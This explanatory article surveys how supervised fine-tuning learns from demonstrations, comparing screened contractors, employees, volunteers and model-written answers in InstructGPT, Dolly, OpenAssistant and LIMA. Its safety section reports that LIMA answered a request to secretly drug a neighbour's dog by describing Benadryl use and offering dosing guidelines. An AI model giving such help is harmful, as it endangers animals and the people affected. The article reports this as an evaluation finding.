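# Expert-written demonstrations versus model-generated data in supervised fine-tuning

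## How supervised fine-tuning learns from example answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. Each pair of prompt and answer is called a demonstration. SFT follows pretraining, the far longer stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. For InstructGPT, the instruction-following models that OpenAI made its default in January 2022, contractors who had passed a screening test wrote the answers. Models now write most SFT answers. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of an online textbook, judges that model-written answers have "largely won" in SFT, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. Whether this switch made the trained models worse depends on what a model learns from a demonstration,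 and on what else changed in the datasets when models replaced people as the writers.

### What a base model does with a question

A base model continues text. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022) reports a similar example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might respond with more requests of the same kind, such as to explain climate change or the big bang. Both responses are acceptable by the standard of pretraining, because lists of similar questions are common in written text, which makes another question a likely continuation.

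Base models differ a good deal in how often they answer a bare question. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested several open base models and found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which the paper calls a "nearly pure base model", answered least often, though it did better when a template marked where the question ended and the answer began. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) attributes the Qwen2.5 models' tendency to answer to the large amount of model-generated text in their pretraining. A study that starts from Qwen2.5 therefore measures what demonstrations add to a model that already follows instructions to some degree.

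The conversational format is new to many base models too. Chat systems wrap each message in special tokens that show who is speaking and where the message ends. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of a small Qwen3 model produced gibberish when prompted this way. SFT fixes this quickly. In a training exercise that accompanies *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a base model of about one billion parameters at first rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the speaker markers. After a few hundred steps of training on human-written demonstrations, it gives short answers and stops.

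Base models can have abilities that their usual responses don't show. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Zeng et al., 2026) compared 14 base models with their finished counterparts on tasks that require using tools over several steps. The base models were given a light harness, consisting of a simple system prompt and a forgiving parser for tool calls. The finished models did much better on single attempts, but with 128 attempts per task, the base models often solved more tasks at least once. On WebShop, a shopping benchmark, the base version of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 solved over 85% of tasks at least once, compared with 56% for the finished version. The finished version was more consistent, solving 26% of tasks on every attempt, while the base version solved none on every attempt. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of demonstrations, because the finished models had been through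 reinforcement learning as well as SFT, under recipes their makers have not fully published. But the results are consistent with OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which says that InstructGPT's training as a whole "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. That training used under 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. On this view, a base model needs demonstrations mainly to make a useful answer its usual response to a question, rather than one possible continuation among many.

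### The loss function

Training needs a number that falls as the model gets better at reproducing the answers. The standard choice, as *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) sets it out, is the negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. Averaged over a dataset, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

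Here $x$ is the prompt and $y=(y_1,\ldots,y_T)$ is the answer, a sequence of $T$ tokens. The outer sum and the division by $N$ average the loss over the $N$ demonstrations in the dataset $D$. The model's parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts. The model assigns probability $p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ to the answer's $t$-th token, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens, $y_{<t}$. The logarithm is natural. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gives it probability 1, and its contribution grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Gradient descent changes $\theta$ in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss.

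Pretraining sums the loss over every token of a text, whereas SFT sums it over only the answer's tokens. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains this by splitting the log-probability of the whole sequence into one part for the prompt and one for the answer given the prompt, then setting the prompt's part to zero. Practitioners call this masking. The model still takes the prompt as input, but it isn't trained to write prompts. For conversations with several turns, trainers compute the loss on either the assistant's last reply or all of its replies, and mask the user's messages in both cases.

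At each position, the target distribution puts probability 1 on the token the author chose and 0 on every other token in the vocabulary. If the author wrote "begin", then "start" and "giraffe" both have a target probability of 0. The loss doesn't separate facts, reasoning and phrasing, so training on a doctor's answer pushes the model towards the doctor's knowledge and punctuation by the same mechanism. During training, the model predicts each token from the author's earlier tokens, whereas when it generates an answer it predicts from its own. On-policy training, which uses text sampled from the model itself, aims to remove this mismatch.

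### Perplexity, and how far the model has to move

Perplexity restates the loss in a more readable form. It is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

Before fine-tuning, a model might give each token a probability of 0.5 in one ten-token answer and 0.1 in another. The loss is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

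| Probability of each token | Loss per token | Perplexity | Loss for the whole answer | Chance of sampling exactly this answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 nats | 2 | 6.9 nats | 1 in 1,024 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 nats | 10 | 23.0 nats | 1 in 10 billion |

Other things equal, training on unfamiliar text changes a model's parameters more than training on familiar text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Suppose the model gives each token of a familiar answer a probability of 0.5 and each token of an unfamiliar one a probability of 0.1, and training is to raise them all to 0.9. The loss must then fall by 0.59 nats per token for the familiar answer and by 2.20 for the unfamiliar one, nearly four times as much. Individual updates are also larger for the unfamiliar answer, because the gradient on the correct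 token's score is proportional to one minus the token's current probability, which starts at 0.9 for the unfamiliar answer and 0.5 for the familiar one. The total change in the parameters also depends on the step size, the number of passes through the data and whether the demonstrations call for similar changes.

An average over tokens can hide a single very unlikely one. If nine tokens have probability 0.9 and the tenth has 0.001, perplexity is only about 2.2, close to that of the familiar answer in the table, even though the tenth token accounts for most of the loss. A specialist's answer can follow this pattern, with ordinary prose around one name or number to which the model assigned a low probability.

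The difference between familiar and unfamiliar answers can be measured in real models. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) compared the perplexity, a measure of how surprising text is to a model, of human answers and answers by OpenAI's GPT-4. They measured it on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model they were about to fine-tune. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, perplexity was 4.54 for the human solutions and 2.35 for GPT-4's. On algebra problems it was 5.83 and 2.20, and on ECQA, where people had written explanations for commonsense questions, it was 51.3 and 6.35. In nats per token, the logarithm of perplexity, the human text was roughly twice as surprising each time. Ren and colleagues attribute the high ECQA figure to the variety of ways people phrase such explanations and to models' heavier exposure to mathematics and code.

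Across many fine-tuning runs, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) found that datasets with lower perplexity under the base model tended to bring larger gains, and that perplexity predicted gains better than answer length or closeness of topic did. This is a correlation, and the most familiar examples are not always the best choice, since *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the best level of difficulty rises with the amount of training data. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether an answer is correct or useful. Low perplexity may mean that the model can learn the answer easily, or that the answer contains little to learn. For example, *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) describes padding answers with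 repetitive steps, which made their perplexity lower than that of GPT-4's ordinary answers.

### Who writes, who selects, and how many

The loss is computed from the prompts and answers in the examples and has no term for authorship, so a human author can affect the model only through the tokens in the dataset. Those tokens depend on who wrote the prompts, who wrote the answers, who selected the examples, and how many examples there are. Comparisons between "human data" and "synthetic data" often change several of these at once. No Robots, a well-regarded human-written dataset from soon after ChatGPT's release, has about 10,000 examples. Tülu 3, a later collection built largely with models, has over a million, or about 500 million training tokens by Lambert's estimate. If a model trained on Tülu 3 does better than one trained on No Robots, who wrote the answers is only one possible reason.

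An example answer to the invented prompt "My father takes warfarin and has a bad cold. Can he have ibuprofen?" could come from several sources. A contractor with general writing skills reads up on warfarin, a blood thinner, for five minutes and writes three clear sentences saying no, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding, and suggesting that the user ask a pharmacist what to take. A pharmacist gives the same verdict and adds what the contractor didn't know to look for, that some cold remedies already contain ibuprofen or a related drug, and that several days of regular paracetamol, the usual substitute, can strengthen warfarin's effect. A forum user answered a nearly identical question years ago with a story about an uncle who ended up in hospital, and a researcher keeps the post because it collected votes. A stronger model takes a few seconds to write six paragraphs with headings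 and a list of warning signs, an answer that is most likely correct but may include one invented detail. Or the model in training answers the question twenty times, and a person or a program keeps one answer that passes a check.

All five cases use the same prompt, but the selector's job differs. With the pharmacist, selection happened mostly before any writing, when somebody chose the pharmacist. With the forum post, voters did much of it. When a model trains on its own answers, nearly everything it learns comes from the choice of which samples to keep. If it trains on unfiltered random samples of its own output, the first updates cancel out on average, because the model already produces each answer at the same rate as it appears in the data.

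### Three meanings of "expert"

The literature uses "expert" for at least three kinds of author, including generalists who passed a screening test and credentialed professionals like the pharmacist. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) chose contractors mainly for their agreement with the researchers' judgments and for how well they handled sensitive prompts. The test did not cover medicine, law or any other field. These generalists and professionals have different skills. A contractor may write more clearly than a pharmacist but miss the paracetamol, so evidence about one kind of expert is weak evidence about the other.

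In the remaining sense, used in many recent papers, the expert is a stronger model, or one specialised in a domain such as mathematics or code. Lambert describes laboratories in which separate groups build "expert models" that act as teachers for one final model. A teacher is the model that supplies the answers, a student is the model that trains on them, and distillation is training a student on a teacher's outputs or token probabilities. An expert-written demonstration, by contrast, has an answer from a person chosen for skill, either through a screening test or for professional knowledge. If a model wrote the answer, the demonstration is model-generated, no matter who wrote the prompt or how capable the teacher is.

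### Preference data and the yardsticks

After SFT, most widely used models are also trained on preference data, which consists of judgments about which of several answers is better. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers earned higher predicted scores. Where a task has a checkable result, such as a sum or a program that must pass tests, the check itself can supply the reward. People can produce preference data more easily than demonstrations, since a contractor who could not have written the pharmacist's answer may still recognise it as the better one. Because every stage of training affects the finished product, only experiments that hold the later stages fixed, or leave them out, show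 what the demonstrations did.

One way to score such experiments is by win rate, the share of prompts on which judges prefer one model's answer to another's. A win rate means little unless the other model is named. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. The judges may be people or language models, known as model judges. Model judges are cheap and don't tire, but their judgments are suspect when they compare human writing with model writing, because they may favour prose that resembles their own.

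A rubric limits the judge's discretion with a written list of criteria, each worth points. Someone who knows the subject has to write the list. For the warfarin question, it might award five points for warning about bleeding, three for naming a safer substitute and two for mentioning combination cold remedies, and subtract points for an invented dose.

Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions with known answers that a model gets right. A script can compute it without a judge, but may miss a correct answer that is in the wrong format. Ren and colleagues' program searched for the words "Final Answer:" and compared the text after them with the correct result. On coding tasks, models that hadn't been trained on the required format struggled to follow it even with examples in the prompt, and the researchers dropped those tests for models trained on other tasks. Since answer format is among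 the first things a model learns in SFT, a gain in accuracy can come partly from better arithmetic and partly from writing the number in the required format.

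## Screened contractors and the first instruction-following models

About 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations for InstructGPT, ranked outputs for its reward model and judged the finished models. OpenAI found them through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. OpenAI kept the team small so that its researchers could stay in close contact with people doing the work full-time. The skills OpenAI selected for determine whether InstructGPT is evidence that skilled writers make better demonstrations.

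### What the screening test measured

Ouyang and colleagues scored candidates on four things. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked several model outputs for the same prompt. The researchers measured how often these flags and rankings agreed with their own. Candidates also answered a small set of sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it could not legally hire by demographic group. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The researchers made the final choice by their own judgment.

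Only one of these measures involved writing, and it used only sensitive prompts, a type that made up about 0.9% of the SFT training set. The screening did not require subject expertise, and a pharmacist could have failed it for disagreeing with the researchers about offensive speech. OpenAI generally told the contractors, whom the paper calls labelers, to skip evaluations that needed expertise they lacked.

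Even so, the contractors were well educated. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, ten had an undergraduate degree and seven had a master's, though none had a doctorate. Most respondents were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

### From prompt to demonstration

OpenAI began with few suitable prompts because users of the original GPT-3 rarely submitted direct instructions. It therefore had labelers write three kinds. For "plain" prompts, they made up any task they liked, aiming for variety. For "few-shot" prompts, they wrote an instruction with several example queries and responses. For "user-based" prompts, they drew on the uses people had described when joining the waiting list for OpenAI's API. OpenAI trained early models on some of the resulting demonstrations and offered them to customers through a web interface called the Playground. It then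 used those customers' prompts as well, after removing personal information and limiting each user to 200 prompts.

The SFT training set contained 12,725 prompts, of which labelers wrote 11,295 and customers 1,430. That total overstates how much original material the labelers produced, because OpenAI made several training examples from a single few-shot instruction by sampling different sets of its worked examples. The answers were also short, averaging 38 tokens for labeler-written prompts (median 18) and 88 for customers' prompts. Including the validation set, the answers total about 620,000 tokens, roughly the length of five novels.

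For each prompt, a labeler tried to work out what its author wanted, skipped it if the task was very unclear, and otherwise wrote an answer. OpenAI gave the labelers written guidelines, which it revised during the project, and a chat room where researchers answered their questions. The labelers put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but OpenAI reversed that order for the final evaluations.

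One published example includes a news article about unemployment and asks for one positive and one negative trend, as bullet points with specified capitals and periods. GPT-3 continued the article, adding more statistics and a quotation from an economist. The labeler wrote two short bullet points in the right format, but the second gives the earlier number of jobless claims as 860,000, while the article has 866,000. Screening did not prevent small errors like this one, and the SFT loss rewards a model for reproducing the error along with the format.

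Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations for 16 epochs, or complete passes through the data. The loss on held-out demonstrations was already rising after the first epoch, which is normally a sign that a model has begun to memorize its training examples. They continued because further training improved both human ratings and the reward model's scores. A likely explanation is that the loss measures how well a model predicts one labeler's exact wording. A model that assigns high probability to its own phrasing incurs a large loss wherever the labeler used different words, even while its answers improve. The researchers chose the final SFT model by its reward model scores, so preference data influenced even the model meant to show the effect of demonstrations alone.

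### How much the demonstrations contributed

Labelers liked plain GPT-3 least. GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt did better, the SFT model better still, and the models that had also gone through reinforcement learning did best. The few-shot prompt was a strong baseline because two of the researchers had each spent an hour searching for good prompts, and the team kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, to few-shot GPT-3 71% of the time, and to the SFT model 73% of the time. The first two figures measure the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

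Ouyang and colleagues also compared the SFT model with models trained on much larger collections. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) introduced FLAN, which turns 62 public research datasets into instructions using ten hand-written templates for each. Ouyang's team fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and, separately, on about a million from T0, a similar collection. Labelers preferred the FLAN model's outputs to the SFT model's only 30% of the time, and the T0 model's only 27% of the time. More data of the same kind would probably not have helped, since the FLAN model's reward score leveled off after about 400,000 examples.

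About 13,000 demonstrations did better than a million examples from public datasets, but this may be due to the tasks they covered rather than the skill of the writers. Public datasets favor tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. A model trained to reply with a category or a short phrase has had little training in writing a story. The SFT model, by contrast, was trained partly on prompts from the same source as the test prompts, although from different customers.

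The comparison helps divide the credit for InstructGPT's gains between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Labelers rated the FLAN and T0 models about level with few-shot GPT-3, which suggests that the SFT model would have beaten few-shot GPT-3 about 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning then gave a 73% win rate over the SFT model, so the gains from the two stages look similar. This estimate is rough, because if preferences combined as chess ratings do, two such gains would give InstructGPT a win rate of about 87% over few-shot GPT-3, well above the 71% it achieved in a direct comparison.

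Demonstrations contributed much less to truthfulness. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. With the standard prompt, 25% of the largest GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 27% for the SFT model and 69% for InstructGPT. SFT raised the share of true answers from 28% to 52%, but nearly all of the increase came from uninformative ones.

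Ouyang and colleagues began reinforcement learning for the paper's InstructGPT models from a separate version of this SFT model, which they had trained on the demonstrations for only two epochs with some pretraining text mixed in. When OpenAI released the models that customers used, it said they had learned from the same human feedback data by a slightly different method. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and its comments report that the method was to fine-tune these models, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Leike told one commenter that these outputs came from a mix of previously trained models.

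Some of the earliest commercial instruction-following models thus learned partly from model-generated demonstrations that screened contractors had selected. The screening test emphasized judging outputs as the researchers would, so it suited selecting answers better than writing them.

### Unscreened judges

OpenAI also hired unscreened labelers from the same two companies to check that InstructGPT had not merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it. These held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened group. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group.

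Screening evidently wasn't necessary for consistent judgments. But this is little evidence of whether it achieved its purpose, because OpenAI selected for agreement with its researchers, and people can agree with one another for reasons the researchers would reject. It is also no evidence of how well unscreened contractors would have written demonstrations. The held-out labelers produced no training data, so every model they compared had learned from the screened group's work or from no labelers at all. Demonstrations by unscreened contractors might have been worse, just as good, or worse only on sensitive prompts.

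### Employees and volunteers

Two projects in 2023 collected answers from people who had not taken a screening test. One was run by the software company Databricks, which used its own staff. According to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), nearly 5,000 employees in 40 countries took part in a "gamified" exercise in which they wrote examples and edited their colleagues' work. They produced about 15,000 pairs of prompts and answers in eight categories, seven of them from the InstructGPT paper. Databricks told the writers to take no information from the web except from Wikipedia. It used the pairs to train Dolly 2.0, which Willison's *Free Dolly* describes as a 12-billion-parameter model built on the open base model Pythia. Databricks acknowledged that Dolly 2.0 lacked some abilities of the original Dolly, such as writing well-formatted letters.

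Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, report that over 13,500 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant, in 35 languages. Anyone could play the user or the assistant, and other volunteers then rated each message for quality and ranked competing replies. Writers earned points when others ranked their replies highly and lost them for spam. Moderators kept a "Trollboard" of the contributors with the most complaints against them. These checks came after people had written their answers, whereas OpenAI had mostly screened its writers beforehand. In a survey of 270 of the volunteers, 89% identified as male and the median age was 26, so they were not a cross-section of the public. A small number of very active users wrote much of the dataset, and the researchers could not rule out that some of them had used automated tools.

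Dolly 2.0 and the OpenAssistant models are hard to compare because their base models differ. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the same base model, LLaMA 13B, on each dataset. They used GPT-4 to compare the resulting models' answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The last column of the table is a simple average of each model's scores on five benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, multilingual reading and code. Untuned LLaMA 13B averages 33.6.

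| Dataset | Source of the answers | Demonstrations | Average answer length (tokens) | Win rate | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Company employees | 15,011 | 91 | 13.7% | 33.9 |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 34,795 | 213 | 58.1% | 32.6 |
| FLAN V2 (sample) | Existing research datasets | 100,000 | 31 | 3.2% | 35.1 |

GPT-4 preferred the model trained on volunteers' answers far more often than the one trained on employees' answers, but the two scored about the same on the benchmarks, and neither scored far from the base model. The FLAN V2 model had the highest benchmark average but almost never won GPT-4's comparisons. The win rates follow the length of the training answers, and Wang and colleagues found the same pattern across all their 13B models, whether people or models had written the data. The correlation between win rate and the average number of unique tokens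 in a model's responses was 0.96. Wang and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 was just counting tokens, and longer answers can be more helpful. Still, much of OpenAssistant's lead over Dolly may come from its volunteers having written more than twice as much per answer as Dolly's employees.

Besides the difference in length, OpenAssistant had different prompts and more than twice as many demonstrations, included conversations with several turns, and had volunteers rank the replies. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the volunteers were better writers than the employees. It also cannot show the effect of screening, since neither project screened its writers.

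Benchmark results for OpenAssistant's own models were similar. Kilcher and colleagues report that a model built on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia averaged 60.28 on a set of standard language tests, compared with 60.33 for Pythia itself. A larger model, built on Falcon 40B and trained only on the top-ranked conversations, averaged 74.0, up from 72.3 for Falcon 40B. Reinforcement learning helped on some tests but not others, whereas OpenAI had seen consistent improvement. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that their reward model may be partly responsible, because it was trained on rankings of human-written replies. OpenAI's was trained on rankings of model outputs, the kind of text a reward model has to score during reinforcement learning.

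### The missing experiment on writers' skill

An experiment on screening would give the same prompts to contractors who had passed the test and contractors who had not. It would train a separate copy of the same base model on each group's answers, using the same number of examples and training settings, and have judges compare the results blind. A third group of professionals, answering questions in their own fields, would show whether subject knowledge adds anything beyond general care and good judgment. The researchers would also need to report results with answer length held constant, because a group that simply wrote more might appear more skilled. OpenAI, Databricks and the OpenAssistant project all had access to enough writers to run this experiment, but none reported such a comparison.

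A related experiment does vary the reliability of the people behind the training data, though they chose labels and did not write answers. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, fine-tuned small language models on classification tasks, such as deciding whether a Wikipedia comment is a personal attack. Some of the crowd workers who had labeled the comments matched the correct label every time, and others less than a tenth of the time. The researchers' method learns a reliability score for each worker along with the model itself, by treating each label as a mixture:

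$$\Pr(\text{worker } i \text{ chooses } y)=r_i\,p_\theta(y\mid x)+(1-r_i)\cdot\frac{1}{K}$$

Here $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to label $y$ for prompt $x$, $K$ is the number of possible labels, and $r_i$ is the worker's reliability, between 0 and 1. The formula reduces to ordinary fine-tuning when $r_i$ is 1, while at 0 the label counts as a random guess and the model learns nothing from it.

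On three datasets labeled by workers whose reliability varied widely, this method beat the best available alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. Ghiasvand and colleagues also simulated groups of three annotators. In one group, one annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two were right 10% of the time. Across all the simulations, their method beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same labels in 152 of 162 set-ups, by an average of 5 points. These results show that ordinary fine-tuning does learn the errors of unreliable annotators, and that a model can do better if it learns which annotators to trust less.

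It is uncertain how far this carries over to demonstrations. Unlike a label, which is either right or wrong, a written answer can be correct but thin, or excellent apart from one invented detail, and a careless writer has no fixed list of options to guess from. The differences in reliability were also extreme. In the tests with real workers, Ghiasvand and colleagues deliberately combined those who agreed most with the correct labels and those who agreed least. OpenAI's screened and unscreened contractors probably differed far less, since they came from the same two companies and judged InstructGPT similarly.

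## Datasets of about a thousand examples

OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT on about 13,000 demonstrations. A year later, in *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used 1,000 to fine-tune the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's open base model, with the standard SFT loss and no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers rated the resulting model, also called LIMA, equal or preferable to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 65% of prompts and to GPT-4 on 43%. *LIMA* is good evidence that fine-tuning on a small dataset can work well. It is much weaker evidence for the value of human experts, because the researchers wrote only a fifth of the answers themselves and took nearly all the rest from websites.

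### Where LIMA's answers came from

The table gives the sources of the 1,000 training answers. The last column multiplies the number of examples by their average length.

| Source of the answers | Examples | Average answer length (tokens) | Share of all answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 | 15% |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 | 15% |
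| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 | 53% |
| Stories from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 | 6% |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a research dataset (edited) | 50 | 92 | 1% |
| The researchers | 200 | 334 | 10% |

Because the SFT loss adds up over tokens, long answers carry more weight than short ones. Measured in tokens, wikiHow supplied about half of what LIMA learned to imitate and the researchers about a tenth, although wikiHow's share may be somewhat lower in practice because the researchers cut off texts at 2,048 tokens. LIMA has few examples, but its answers total about 685,000 tokens, slightly more than InstructGPT's.

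Most of the researchers' work was selecting examples. They took high-scoring questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept the top answer to each if its score was at least 10. They sampled the sites more evenly than in proportion to their size, so that the busiest ones would not dominate. A program then removed answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers in the first person, and answers that mentioned other answers, regardless of how many votes they had. It also deleted links and images from the remaining answers but kept lists and blocks of code.

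The researchers used the title of each wikiHow article as the prompt and its text as the answer, changing the opening "This article" to "The following answer". They chose stories from Reddit by hand because its voters often reward jokes over information.

For the remaining 200 examples, the researchers wrote both the prompts and the answers, drawing on their own interests and those of their friends. They aimed for the uniform tone of a helpful assistant, and in many answers they acknowledged the question before answering it. Preliminary experiments had suggested that this consistency improved the model. One published example advises a nervous newcomer to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and on that subject the researchers were experts. Others give facts about geography and an invitation to a book club. These are careful answers by educated people, much like those of OpenAI's contractors,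 and they are little evidence of what a pharmacist or a lawyer would add.

### What "equal or preferred" hides

The human study used 300 test prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 written by a second group of the researchers. Crowd workers compared an answer from LIMA with one from another model and chose the "significantly better" one or neither. The forum post *MetaAI*, subtitled "less is less for alignment", objects that the headline figures combine LIMA's wins with the ties. It separates them as follows, and the last column here excludes the ties.

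| Other model | LIMA better | Neither | Other model better | LIMA's share of decided comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 67% |
| text-davinci-003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 56% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% | 44% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% | 31% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 24% |

GPT-4 won more than three times as often as LIMA did. If ties are counted in GPT-4's favor, as the paper counted them in LIMA's, GPT-4 was equal or preferred in 82% of comparisons. A tie meant that the worker saw no significant difference between the two answers, not that they were equally good. Still, LIMA beat text-davinci-003 more often than it lost to it, which was a strong result for a model trained without reinforcement learning. GPT-4 was also the best model available at the time of the study.

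The judgments look reasonably sound. On a shared set of 50 comparisons, crowd workers had an agreement score of 82% with one another, counting half a point when only one of them called a tie. GPT-4, given the same instructions, had a score of 78% with the crowd workers. It chose LIMA's answer over its own on 19% of prompts.

Four of the five opponents had different base models from LIMA's, so those comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues trained the fifth, Alpaca 65B, from the same LLaMA model as LIMA, on 52,000 examples whose answers another model had written. LIMA's clear win shows that 1,000 examples can beat 52,000. But the two datasets also differ in their prompts, in the length and style of their answers, and in how much anyone checked them, so the win can't be credited to human authorship alone.

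### Which parts of the dataset mattered

Zhou and colleagues tested three properties of the data by fine-tuning the smaller LLaMA 7B on different sets of examples. They used at least 2,000 examples because training this model on 1,000 was less stable. GPT-3.5 then graded each model's answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

LIMA tested the effect of prompt variety by comparing filtered Stack Exchange data with wikiHow articles, all of which answer "how to" questions. The model trained on Stack Exchange scored significantly higher, though the paper acknowledges that the two sites differ in more than variety. To test quality, it compared filtered with unfiltered Stack Exchange answers, and the model trained on the filtered set scored about half a point higher. To test quantity, it increased the filtered data up to sixteenfold, and the scores stayed flat.

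The grading instructions make the last two findings harder to interpret. A response could earn the top mark only if it was easy to read through "headings, bullet points, or numbered lists". The filters removed short answers and kept lists, so the half-point gain partly reflects the layout that the instructions rewarded. The scores may have stayed flat because a few thousand examples are enough to teach that layout, and a grader scoring mainly helpfulness and presentation could miss slower gains in accuracy.

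The researchers did not run an ablation (an experiment that removes one ingredient to measure its effect) on the 200 answers they wrote, and their 7B experiments did not use those answers. Training LIMA on only the other 800 examples would have shown what the 200 added. Replacing the 200 with a model's answers to the same prompts would have tested the effect of authorship more directly, because the prompts and the number of examples would have stayed the same.

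The researchers did test much smaller additions. LIMA had been trained only on single exchanges, and in six of ten live test conversations it failed to follow a prompt within three turns. They then added 30 dialogues, ten they wrote themselves and 20 edited from Stack Exchange comments, and retrained the model. The share of its replies that they rated excellent rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to one in 46. Six examples with specified layouts, such as a product page with named sections, had a similar effect. A version trained without them did not use the headings requested for a coffee shop's marketing plan, while the full version did, although no training example was a marketing plan.

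Such large effects from so little data are what one would expect if the model could already write a dialogue or a structured plan and only needed to learn when to do so. Both tests added examples of a kind missing from the training data, so they support covering many kinds of request, but they cannot show whether a person has to write the examples.

The evidence on safety is thinner. The 1,000 examples include 13 harmful or offensive prompts, with answers that fully or partly refuse and explain why. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When asked how to drug a neighbor's barking dog without it looking suspicious, it began, "I have used Benadryl (diphenhydramine) to quiet dogs before," and offered dosing guidelines. It wrote like a forum user describing personal experience, a voice the Stack Exchange filter was meant to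 exclude. Zhou and colleagues did not report the same test on a version without the 13 examples, and *MetaAI* points out that they did not run the 30 prompts on the rival models either, so there is nothing to compare the 80% figure with.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues offered LIMA as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining. Alignment, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

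If the hypothesis is correct, the knowledge of the person writing a demonstration would be mostly irrelevant. A pharmacist's answer about warfarin would teach the model how to lay out a medical answer, and the model would fill in the pharmacology from pretraining. A contractor or another model could teach the same layout. But if fine-tuning can also add knowledge or skill, the pharmacist's knowledge may matter a great deal.

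LIMA's success is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. A model can learn to give pleasing answers from 1,000 examples and still have much to gain from more. *MetaAI* criticizes the study for relying on preferences and reporting no standard benchmarks of knowledge, truthfulness or reasoning. Commenters on the post replied that benchmarks also have faults, including questions that leak into training data, and that assistant training rarely improves scores on tests of knowledge. The results for Dolly and OpenAssistant are consistent with the second reply, since their benchmark averages stayed close to those of their base models. If assistant training can change which answers people prefer with little effect on benchmark scores, a study needs to report both preferences and scores.

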